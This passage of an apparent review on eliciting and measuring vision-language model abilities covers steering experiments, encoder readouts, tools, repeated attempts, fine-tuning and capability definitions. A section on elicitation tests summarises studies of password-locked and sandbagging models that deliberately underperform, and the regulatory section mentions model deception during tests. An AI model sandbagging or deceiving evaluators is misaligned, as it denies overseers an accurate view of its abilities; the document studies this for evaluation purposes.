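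- *h*(*p*, *ℓ*) is the state of token *p* at layer *ℓ*, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces it. Here *p* is the object's name.
- *C*(source, *ℓ*) is the average state for the quadrant where the object really is.
- *C*(target, *ℓ*) is the average state for the quadrant that the researchers want the model to choose instead.
- *α* sets the strength of the change and is usually 5.

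Suppose one number in the state averages 2.0 for objects in the top left and 1.6 for objects in the bottom right. To move a dog from the top left to the bottom right, the formula adds 5 × (1.6 − 2.0) = −2.0 to that number and applies the same calculation to every other number. The averages exclude the question being tested.

Wang and Xu measured how often the target letter then had the highest score of the four immediately after the prompt, and subtracted the rate after a random change of the same size. The table gives the largest difference at any layer, in percentage points.

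| Model | Letter only | Step by step | Describe where, then letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8.9 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 16.8 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 16.8 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.8 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
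| Janus-Pro-7B | 32.5 | 0.0 | 40.3 |

Prompting with "Let's think step by step" brought the immediate effect close to zero in eight of the ten models. The effect returned when the prompt asked where the object was. Changing the state of a different word, or changing the state along the wrong spatial direction, had an effect of at most about 3 points. So the effect depends on the object's name and on the direction of the change.

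Wang and Xu interpret this as the step-by-step prompt suppressing one route from the object's name to the answer, while prompts about visible evidence keep it open. But a model normally begins a sentence after "Let's think step by step", so the scores of the letters at that point are not yet its answer. The prompt that restored the effect and a second visual prompt they tried both end by asking for only the letter. A fairer comparison would use "Think step by step, then answer with only the letter."

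Their tests with full answers of up to 128 tokens support this objection for some models. In two models, the intervention affected the final answer about as much under the step-by-step prompt as under the letter-only prompt. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, it moved the answer to the target quadrant 11.7 points more often than a random change did under the step-by-step prompt, and 10.6 points more often under the letter-only prompt. For InternVL3-14B, the figures were 6.7 and 7.2. The wording may matter more in Gemma-3-12B, where the effect was less than half as large under the step-by-step prompt (6.1 points against 13.9). Wang and Xu caution that a zero immediate effect doesn't mean the information has gone.

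The effect also depends on the size of the intervention. With *α* = 1, the change equals the average difference between two quadrants, and no model showed an effect above 5.3 points, even under the letter-only prompt. The larger effects come from multiplying that difference by five. They show that the direction can influence the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much it normally does.

DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B showed the largest immediate effect, 40.3 points, when the prompt asked where the object was. But when Wang and Xu let it write full answers under the same prompt, pushing it towards wrong quadrants didn't lower its accuracy, which went from 57.5% to 60.3%. Under the letter-only prompt, its accuracy stayed at 50.0%, while the other nine models lost between 9 and 21 points. Wang and Xu suggest that Janus produces its answers through a process their method doesn't affect.

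The test with full answers may also have used the wrong layer. It is listed as using layer 16, but the effect in Janus under the letter-only prompt was largest at layer 12. On a second set of pictures, the effect was 31.5 points at layer 12 and 0.2 at layer 16. Repeating the test at layer 12 would show whether Janus is an exception. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a large effect on the next token's scores will also appear in full answers.

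(Wang and Xu also report that asking where the object was amplified the effect in Janus almost sixfold. That compares it with the letter-only effect at a layer where the latter was weak. Comparing the largest effects gives an increase of about a quarter.)

### When the vision encoder does better than the full model

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight: VLMs overlook their visual representations*, compared full models with their own vision encoders. (Yan and colleagues' paper on flawed instructions has the same main title but is unrelated.) In one task, the model is shown a marked point in one photograph and must choose the matching point from four marked in another. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took the encoder's numbers for the patch at each point and chose the option whose numbers were most similar to those for the original point.

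These results are for the DINOv2 encoder joined to the 2023 language model Vicuna. In the last column, the full model received a blank picture.

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in another photograph | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Find the same part of a similar object | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Find a part with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
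| Decide which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Decide which painting has the same style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On several tasks, the full model scored about as well as it did with a blank picture, although the encoder had extracted enough information to do much better. Fu and colleagues found that most of this information was still readable in the layers of the language model. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder and the language model together, showed a similar loss.

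However, the researchers helped the encoder a lot by choosing which patches to compare and how to compare them. Their readout is therefore like an extremely directed question. The full model had to find the marks, match them to their letters and work out what the question required. The results suggest that the failure comes after the encoder, but they don't show which of these steps fails. The model's 17.0% on the first task is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which also suggests a bias towards certain letters. One encoder, SigLIP, did no better than chance at finding a part with the same function, scoring 24.8%.

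The wording of the prompt is unlikely to have caused these failures. Fu and colleagues put up to ten extra lists of numbers in front of the prompt and trained these lists on 1,000 examples of each task. Accuracy barely rose, even though the lists can take values that no actual words have.

The encoder's score also doesn't set an upper limit on what the whole model can do. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened visual information and found that the language model could largely make up for it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that language models refine the visual information they receive, although some of the information inside them makes perception worse. A model might therefore work out the theft in the Cookie Theft drawing even if a probe on its encoder found only a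 hand and a jar.

### Whether the prompt changes what the model represents

A request that comes after the picture can't change the states of the picture's tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the text before the picture in two models that allow it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Most of the pictures showed a few coloured shapes, and the text asked, for example, which shape was above the green square.

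Probes were trained to recognize from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when the text only described the shapes or when there was no text. The probes couldn't have relied on the image alone, because the relevant object changed with the question.

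They also tested whether the model used this information. They calculated the average difference between an object's state when the question was about it and when it wasn't, and added this difference to the states of other objects. In one picture with a single green shape, adding it to the state of a blue cross made Qwen2.5-VL-7B count two green shapes. Such interventions changed about 60% of the answers on the counting task and nearly all of them on the other two. Random changes worked less well. Differences calculated from the simple shapes also changed answers about ordinary photographs.

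The prompt also affected how strongly the states represented an object's features. "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" strengthened the representation of shape more than that of colour, and the corresponding prompt about colour did the opposite. When the researchers stopped the relevant object's states from changing in the late layers, the model's preference for the right answer weakened.

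So a prompt placed before the picture can change what these models represent as well as what they report. But the prompts in these experiments marked or strengthened features already in the picture, such as a red circle. The experiments don't show that a prompt about motives would lead a model to infer a motive while processing the picture.

When the picture comes before the prompt, the prompt's wording can still change what the model stores in the prompt's own tokens. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that models store information about the whole picture in the tokens of requests such as "describe the image". For the same drawing, the tokens of "How is the woman related to the children?" may store different information.

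Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested when a model needs access to a picture by cutting the connections to the picture's tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered counting questions about photographs it had received in an earlier turn. Cutting the connections from the question lowered the accuracy of direct answers, while cutting them only from the answer did not. The model evidently took some of what it needed from the picture while processing the question. So a correct answer to a follow-up question may rest on information that the model took from the picture only after writing its description.

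Step-by-step answers lost accuracy when the researchers cut the connections from the answer. In tests with computer-generated scenes, the loss was smaller once the model had written down the colours it needed. Osaka and colleagues warn that even where accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still use the information, because the information can reach the answer by another route.

### From quadrants to motives

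When a model leaves the theft out of an open description, it may have already inferred the theft, or it may infer it only when asked. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but evidence from inside the model could help.

To find out, an evaluator would need many pairs of pictures like the drawing and its edited version, in which the mother hands the boy the cookies. She would give the model the open prompt with each picture and train a probe to distinguish thefts from gifts, using the model's internal states at the prompt's tokens and at the tokens of the description it writes. She would then compute the average difference between the states for thefts and those for gifts, and add this direction to the model's states or subtract it from them. If subtracting it made the model describe a theft as a gift when asked what the children are doing, and random changes didn't, the model would very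 probably be using that information to answer. If the same direction was also active while the model wrote an open description that never mentions stealing, that would be good evidence that the model had reached a conclusion it didn't report.

If the probe succeeded only under the directed prompt, the question probably triggered the inference. If it failed under both prompts, the result would show very little, because the information might be in other tokens or in a form that a simple probe can't read.

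Finding a motive this way would be harder than locating a dog, because there are only four quadrants but no fixed list of motives. Pictures of theft may also share many features that have nothing to do with intention. These experiments used open models and dealt mostly with positions, colours, shapes, counts and the presence of objects. None tested whether a model represents a motive or a story that it doesn't mention. The companies behind models such as GPT-4o don't release internal states, so outside evaluators can't run these tests on them. GPT-4o added 116 relationships on CogBench when the prompt asked for them, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it had already inferred them while writing its open descriptions.

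## Raising the score by means other than wording

Evaluators who can't look inside a model can still do more than word a question well. They can show the model worked examples, let it reason for longer, provide software for enlarging and measuring the picture, let it try several times, or train it further. A directed prompt is weak elicitation compared with some of these. Chartography, a test of reading specialist charts, consists entirely of directed questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model scored 42.6% on them with the picture alone and 86.2% with image tools.

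Each of these methods can also supply something the model lacked. When that happens, a higher score is weaker evidence about the ability the evaluator wanted to measure.

### Worked examples

A worked example is a sample picture with a good answer, which the evaluator puts in the prompt before the test picture. For the Cookie Theft drawing, the example might be a picture of a birthday party with a description of how the guests are related and why one of them is crying. This shows the model how much interpretation the evaluator wants. It also turns an open request into a directed one, so the result no longer measures what the model mentions spontaneously.

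Examples are easy to add to a prompt, and they sometimes help with visual tasks. Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI and Google on five scatterplot tasks, such as locating clusters and outliers. They found OpenAI's models and Gemini 2.5 Flash usable for some of these tasks, especially when the prompt included examples.

A worked example can also teach a model a rule. Surge AI, the company behind Chartography, describes a question about the stone apron that protects the ground below a drainage pipe. The flow in the question was below the range the chart plots for that pipe diameter. Engineers then use the curve's lowest plotted value, but most models extended the curve beyond the chart, and none applied the rule. If an evaluator added a worked example that followed the rule and the models then succeeded, they might only have copied the rule from the example.

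Varying the number of examples helps to separate the two effects. If the first example brings most of the gain and the next nine add little, the model probably just needed to know what kind of answer to give. If the score keeps rising with each example, the model may be learning the task from them. The examples should also include pictures where nothing is wrong, because a model shown only secret wrongdoing could easily start reporting it everywhere.

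### More thinking time

Many recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Extra reasoning doesn't change the weights learned in training, so a success at high effort shows that the model could already do the task, given enough time. But the result only describes the model's behaviour at that setting, and users who pay for less reasoning may get worse answers.

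Thinking longer doesn't reliably correct a model's misreading of a picture. The best model scored 45% on Chartography when Surge AI published it. Some models produced far more text than others without reading the charts any better. In long chains of thought, models often kept their first misreading and built on it.

Guo and colleagues found no benefit either when they tested GPT-5.2 at five effort levels on their photographs of familiar things with a part edited out. It recognized that the part was missing in 77 of 118 pictures with reasoning switched off, 78 at low effort and 68 at the highest setting. The decline could be due to chance. The answer "visible but hard to see" increased more clearly, from 10 pictures to 26, so the extra reasoning seems to have made GPT-5.2 less definite without making it more accurate. The comparison is limited because the prompt asked for written reasoning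 at every setting, so even the lowest level included some.

### Tools for enlarging and measuring

The Chartography scores are the clearest published comparison of a recent model with and without tools. The test has 100 questions about charts such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer, such as 100 to 101 cm for the height of a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile of a growth chart.

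With tools, the model could crop the image and write programs to analyse it. Suppose it finds that the 100 cm gridline is at pixel row 640, the 105 cm line at row 590 and the curve at row 635 (these numbers are invented). Five centimetres then span 50 rows, and the curve is 5 rows above the 100 cm line, so the answer is

100 + 5 × (5 ÷ 50) = 100.5 cm.

Anthropic ran three models on Chartography and two other visual tests, all at maximum effort, and averaged five runs. In BenchCAD, a model sees a machine part from several sides and writes a program that builds it in 3D. The score is the volume shared by the model's shape and the original part, divided by the total volume they cover together. GDP.pdf consists of professional tasks based on long documents, and its score is the percentage of marking criteria that the answers meet.

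| Model | Chartography, without → with tools | BenchCAD, without → with tools | GDP.pdf, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% → 86.2% | 0.437 → 0.843 | 85.4% → 85.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% → 84.2% | 0.376 → 0.675 | 82.7% → 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% → 83.0% | 0.366 → 0.821 | 83.4% → 85.5% |

Fable 5.1 gained 43.6 points on Chartography. The test has only 100 questions, so that figure has a standard error of up to about 6 points, but the gain is far too large to be luck. The 2-point difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 with tools could easily be chance.

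The tools removed about three quarters of the errors for all three models, which shrank the spread between them from 13 points to about 3. On BenchCAD, tools widened the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. The two were almost level without tools, but Opus 5 was well ahead with them. A model with tools can build its part, look at the result and correct the program, and Opus 5 was evidently much better at this. So a test without tools can exaggerate or hide the difference between two models, depending on the task.

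The Chartography gain is less clear evidence about the models' vision. Surge AI reports that models often chose the right curve and then misjudged its position, the sort of mistake that measuring pixels corrects. Fable 5.1 therefore plausibly already knew what to read in many of the charts it got wrong, but its programs, rather than its vision, may have read the values. The 86.2% is good evidence of what Fable 5.1 can do with this software, and the 42.6% is better evidence of how well it reads charts unaided.

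An evaluator could narrow this down by offering only the cropping tool. If most of the gain remained, that would show the model can read the values itself once the detail is large enough. Anthropic tested cropping and programming together, so its scores don't show how much each tool contributed.

Some tools take over even more of the perception. *ChartAgent* (2025) describes a system that divides a question about a chart into steps, such as finding the legend or the axes, and uses separate software to detect and outline the parts. The system solved an example that GPT-4o got wrong, but because the result depended on the whole system, we can infer little from it about what GPT-4o had seen.

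Newer models need less of this help. Anthropic's web page for the model it released in November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores on Chartography without tools of 73.4% for that model and 44.8% for Fable 5.1. (Fable 5.1's system card gives a slightly lower figure, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of a 100-question test.) The same page lists 71.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 72.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and the leaderboard on Surge AI's *Chartography* page lists 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. There seem to be no public scores with tools for the OpenAI and Google models, and no public Chartography score of any kind for GPT-6.2 Astra.

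Fable 5.2 thus closed about two thirds of the gap between Fable 5.1's scores with and without tools. Fable 5.2 is a different model with different training, so its result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 could have reached 73% without tools under a better prompt. The Chartography questions are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them or on similar charts.

Changing the model also mattered more than changing the prompt in an earlier comparison. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4V on 107 questions about charts, while different prompts had only small effects. But the questions came from cases that GPT-4V had already failed, which exaggerates the difference between the models.

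### Where tools did not help

Guo and colleagues let three models crop their edited photographs, adjust brightness and contrast, or convert them to pure black and white. Gemini 3 Flash correctly reported the missing part in 83 of 118 pictures without these tools and 88 of 117 with them. Qwen 3.5 Flash improved from 56 to 61, and Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed at 57. (Two of the changes printed in the paper, +4.0 and −0.9 points, don't match its own scores, which give +4.9 and 0.)

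In one case, a model cropped and enlarged the tail of an aeroplane. The enlarged picture clearly showed that the horizontal stabilizer was missing, but the model concluded that its crop had cut the stabilizer off. A sharper picture would not have helped, because the model already had the evidence it needed.

They also gave ten models a message from a simulated object detector that was always right about the missing part. On average, correct answers rose from 56% to 66% when the message came before the model's answer, and to 64% when it came afterwards and the model could reconsider. Even with the message, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about only 58% of the pictures when the message came before its answer and 48% when it came afterwards.

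Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' expectations resist outside evidence. That explanation is reasonable for the aeroplane, but the detector experiment supports it less convincingly. The message reported the part as undetected "with low confidence", which a model could take to mean that the detector was unsure. Some distrust of such a message is also sensible, because real detectors miss a lot. OWLv2, one of two that the researchers tested, found the part in only 47% of the unedited photographs at its default setting. A model that accepted every message would have scored 100% on the edited pictures without looking at them.

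The contrast with Chartography suggests that tools help most when a model has misjudged something that software can measure, and least when it expects to see something that isn't there. But the two tests also used different models and different tools. Running Fable 5.1 on the edited photographs, with its full set of tools, would show how much the kind of task matters.

Cropping the Cookie Theft drawing might help a model notice the boy's hand in the jar, but no tool can measure whether he has permission to take the cookies.

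### Several attempts

A model that omits the theft from one description may include it in the next. If the chance of including it is *p* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts includes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 10%, the chance of at least one mention in ten attempts is 65%. One clear mention of the theft is evidence that the model can infer it from the picture, provided that its descriptions of pictures without a theft don't mention one. Errors accumulate in the same way, so a false alarm that appears in 5% of descriptions has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts.

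Counting a question as correct if at least one of several attempts is right works poorly for multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. Even with open questions, this score measures something useful only if the user, or a program, can recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. Taking the most common answer avoids this problem, but it fails whenever the model usually makes the same mistake.

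Anthropic averaged Fable 5.1's scores over five runs of Chartography without tools and got 42.6%, which estimates the result of a single attempt. The share of questions the model could answer at least once in five attempts may be much higher. If it got the same questions right every time, that share would also be 42.6%, but if it had an equal chance on every question, the share would be about 94%. Calculating the actual share requires the results for each question, so evaluators should publish them.

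### Further training

In fine-tuning, an evaluator trains the model on extra examples, which changes its internal numbers. This is the strongest of these methods but also the hardest to interpret, because with enough examples a model can learn a task it could not do before, or learn shortcuts in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model that did better than radiologists on questions about X-rays, without ever receiving the X-rays.

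The amount of training a model needs is a clue to whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. If 20 descriptions of other scenes are enough to make a model mention motives in new pictures, it very probably could already infer motives and has learned to include them. If it needs 100,000 pictures labelled with motives, the training may well have taught the inference. An evaluator can strengthen the argument by giving the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training can't be revealing a hidden ability.

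Training can also fail to carry over to new material. Guo and colleagues tested NegAwareQwen-27B, which two of them had fine-tuned for an earlier paper to notice missing objects in pictures where the absence is easier to spot. It recognized the missing part in only 42.5% of the edited photographs, a lower share than any of the ten main models. They suggest that its training was too narrow or that the model was too small. Without a score for the same model before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the training helped.

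### Tests on abilities known to be there

When an elicitation method fails on an ordinary model, the evaluator can't tell whether the method was too weak or the ability was missing. Some researchers have therefore tested the methods on models whose full ability they knew, because they had themselves trained the models to perform below it. The share that a method recovers is

share recovered = (score after elicitation − reduced score) ÷ (full score − reduced score).

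If a model scores 20% in its reduced state and 80% at its best, a method that raises the score to 68% has recovered 48 points of the 60-point difference, or 80%.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) is an early study of this kind. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability, and it could also recover abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's own attempts, training on those grades still often worked, but less reliably, which is a problem for testing abilities beyond what people can demonstrate.

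Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with weaker methods. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the models' real ability, but steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal states, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the models they had made hardest to elicit. Combining methods generally helped, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

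Taylor and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* ("sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming). Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance. The same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been sandbagging, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model had been.

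These studies used language models on text tasks, so the results may not carry over to pictures. The models' performance had also been lowered artificially. A model that leaves the theft out because its training captions rarely mention such things may respond to much milder methods. But if the vision encoder lost the boy's hand, no number of demonstrations will recover it. Evaluators could run the same kind of test on a multimodal model trained to leave relationships out of its descriptions, and measure how much of the loss each method recovers.

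### Deciding when to stop

There is always another method to try, so an evaluator should write down a stopping rule before seeing any results. The simplest is a fixed budget, for example two sets of worked examples, three effort levels, one set of tools, five attempts per picture and 40 hours of work. Every model in a comparison should get the same budget, because otherwise the one whose evaluators worked longest has an advantage. Stopping as soon as the score passes some target is a bad rule, because a lucky result is then likely to end the search.

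As with choosing a wording, the evaluator also needs to choose the method on one set of pictures and report its score on another. Using the same pictures for both can inflate the score, as it did for the object detectors that Guo and colleagues tested. A detector reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The detector YOLOE gave the right answer for 52.1% of the photographs at a standard threshold, and for 61.0% at the best threshold for those same photographs. The researchers reasonably describe the second figure as an upper bound, and the score on new photographs would probably be lower.

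Plotting the score against effort shows whether more work is still raising it. Suppose the score on the pictures used for development is 48% after 5 hours, 57% after 10, 62% after 20 and 63% after 40. The last doubling added one point, which is one picture out of 100, so another 40 hours of the same work would probably add little. The evaluator then measures the chosen method once on the held-out pictures.

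Scores can also be plotted against thinking time and cost. Anthropic plotted Chartography scores at several effort levels, with and without tools, and found that tools could raise the score at a much lower cost than extra thinking alone. In a programming test, it saved each model's work at intervals and calculated what the score would have been if every task had stopped at that point. A team of five copies of Fable 5.1 was the fastest to reach a score of 0.6, but an arrangement in which one copy could start others as needed finished with the highest score, so which arrangement did best depended on when the test stopped.

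A flat curve shows only that the method that produced it has stopped helping. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on Chartography at its maximum effort setting, which left no higher setting to try, but giving it tools doubled the score. Before stopping, it is worth trying at least one different kind of method that addresses the most likely cause of the remaining errors. Cropping might help if the model misses small details, and a few demonstrations might help if it seems to leave out conclusions from habit.

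## Deciding what the scores show about capability

A model's scores on the same pictures can vary widely with the prompt. On CogBench, GPT-4o named 77 of 263 relationships under the open prompt and 193 under the directed one. An evaluator can't tell which number describes its ability to work out relationships without deciding what it means for a model to have an ability. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed ways to decide.

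### Knowing something and showing it

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) takes a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew for people and applies it to machines. Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they do with that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Apparently they expect unsupported objects to fall, and they drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

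Obstacles of this kind can make machines look stranger than they are. Some image classifiers confidently label a pattern of bars as a crossword puzzle. People would never call it that, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same restriction, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance. So Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each before concluding that people and machines differ.

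An unclear request could be another such obstacle, since a machine may misinterpret it and report the wrong features. If that happened on CogBench, the score of 193 relationships is much closer to GPT-4o's competence than the score of 77.

However, someone first has to decide which obstacles are superficial, and that depends on the competence being tested. If the test is whether a model can infer relationships, not knowing that the evaluator wants them is a superficial obstacle. But if the test is whether it can recognize what matters in a scene, needing a hint could be a sign that it lacks that competence.

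### Success when the model tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct across a range of test items whenever it "tries" to do the task. A model counts as trying if an attempt at the task is the best explanation of its output, so the definition doesn't assume that models have a will.

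The background conditions include the prompt and the method of picking tokens. Poor conditions may cause a model to make mistakes even if it has the capability, just as someone skilled at telling antique vases from forgeries may make mistakes in bad lighting.

Harding and Sharadin also suggest a test for trying. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" should give another answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The test excludes prompts that give the model the answer. If a prompt includes an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is right but doesn't change with the numbers, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

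For the Cookie Theft drawing, the evaluator could ask how the woman is related to the children, then edit the kitchen into a classroom and give the woman a teacher's badge. The answer should change from "mother" to "teacher", but it should stay the same if only the curtains change. A model that passes such tests on many pictures, and is usually right, can infer relationships. Its open descriptions would be no evidence against this if they were never attempts to state a relationship. Harding and Sharadin would discard them before calculating the success rate. (Nobody seems to have made such edits for CogBench, so GPT-4o's 193 correct relationships don't complete the test.)

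Discarding the outputs in which a model doesn't attempt the task can make it look more capable than it is. Suppose a model mentions a relationship in 30 of 100 open descriptions and gets 27 right. It succeeds in 90% of its attempts, but it may have made them on the 30 easiest pictures. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of items, and they suggest reporting how often it tries.

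The test can also suggest that a model didn't try when it failed to see the edit. A model that doesn't detect the teacher's badge will answer "mother" both times, so an evaluator using the test would discard an answer that should count as an error. Large, obvious edits would reduce this risk. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test is coarse and that an evaluator may sometimes have to examine the model's internals.

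"Reliably" also needs to be defined with a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates stable ability from lucky guesses by setting a minimum probability of success. GPT-4o's 73.4% on relationships under the directed prompt would meet a minimum of 70% but not one of 80%, so an evaluator should set the minimum before seeing the scores. The minimum also has to apply to a group of similar items. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because ambiguous wording or chance may have caused it.

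### The dispute over the real score

One side holds that the directed score is closer to the model's real ability, because an open request doesn't specify what the description is for. People also leave a lot out of their descriptions. If a colleague described a photograph of your family without saying who was married to whom, you wouldn't conclude that she couldn't tell.

The other side holds that judging what matters without being asked is itself an ability. The question "How is the woman related to the children?" directs the model to three people and one kind of fact in the drawing, so the model doesn't have to do that part of understanding it. Shin's written medical cases support treating this as a separate ability. The four models tested on them did almost equally well when asked for all significant findings, but differed widely in how often they volunteered the dangerous one. That difference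 could reflect how strictly each model follows instructions more than how well it judges danger.

Harding and Sharadin's account is compatible with both positions because it requires the evaluator to name the ability first. If the ability is inferring a relationship on request, the open prompt is a poor way to reveal it. If the ability is deciding unasked what a viewer needs to know, the directed question does some of that task for the model, so a correct answer doesn't count as success. The test for trying also applies here. A model that warns about the boy's wobbling stool should drop the warning when the image is edited so that all the stool's legs are on the floor.

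The two views do make different predictions:

| Test | Prediction if the request was unclear | Prediction if the model judges importance poorly |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose of the description but name no topics | Most of the gap disappears | Most of the gap remains |
| Ask for the three most important things in the picture | The model and people choose similar things | The model often chooses things that people rate as trivial |
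| Give people the same open request | People leave out much the same things | People include the important things that the model leaves out |

The closest evidence, from Yan and colleagues' test of flawed instructions, is mixed. The system message asking for caution made the request clearer without naming any flaw. It closed roughly half of the gap between GPT-4o's unasked and asked scores, but less than a third of the gap for o3. Some of the remaining gap may come from the hint in the direct questions.

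On CogBench, the first view seems to explain the missing relationships better, because the open prompt gave GPT-4o no purpose by which to judge what was important. But the directed score still doesn't measure everything people mean by understanding a scene. If a prompt explains that the reader is blind and about to enter the kitchen, and the model still describes the curtains and omits the water on the floor, an unclear request is no longer a good explanation for the omission.

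### Choosing the score for the purpose

For an assistant that receives vague requests, the spontaneous score matters most, and omissions that could hurt someone should carry more weight. For example, a blind user could slip on a wet floor that the model didn't mention, even if it would have done so when asked.

The directed score is the right measure for a specified task. If an insurer always asks a model what caused the damage in a photograph, the evaluator should use the insurer's exact prompt and count false alarms. Harding and Sharadin call this kind of ability deployment-specific. The test should vary only the conditions that users can change. A filter that perfectly blocked certain answers would remove an ability from the product but not from the model inside it.

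To rule out a dangerous ability, such as working out a stranger's home address from holiday photographs, an evaluator needs to use the strongest elicitation she can. A stalker can try hundreds of prompts and needs only one to work. If the model's weights are public, he can also train it further. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that an ability that appears after very little training was probably there before. Even the best score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so the developer should leave a safety margin above it.

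To compare models with people, evaluators need to give both equivalent instructions. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against measuring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Comparing GPT-4o's open descriptions with those of CogBench's annotators would make this mistake, because the annotators had much more direction. Even identical wording may not be enough if people and models understand it differently. Psychologists who study how reward affects learning give water to rats and stickers to children, because the same reward would not motivate both. For picture descriptions, evaluators can at least tell people and models the same things about what the description is for and how long it should be.

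For comparing models, Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the most successful conditions for each model, even if that means different prompts. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always using the same scoring rules, but using identical prompts only when they suit the goal of the comparison. A shared prompt can show which model handles that prompt better, but a low score may mean only that the prompt suits the model badly.

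### What official documents require

The EU's Code of Practice helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following it is optional because developers may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, so it doesn't govern ordinary tests of picture description.

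For those models, Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must minimize both under-elicitation (failing to bring out an ability) and deception by the model during the test. They must also match what people misusing the model could do and how developers expect others to use it. Examples include more computing time for each answer, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Under a general principle in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories may use less advanced methods if these can conclusively rule out systemic risk, which a model's failure under one open prompt could hardly do. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 also requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results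 to hold outside the test.

US guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft on testing language models, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results, and there seems to be no final version yet. In November, the agency asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the US government now uses for advanced AI, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they use it. NIST's *New Report* also warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may conflate different notions of performance. Calling a spontaneous score "capability" without further explanation is a good example.

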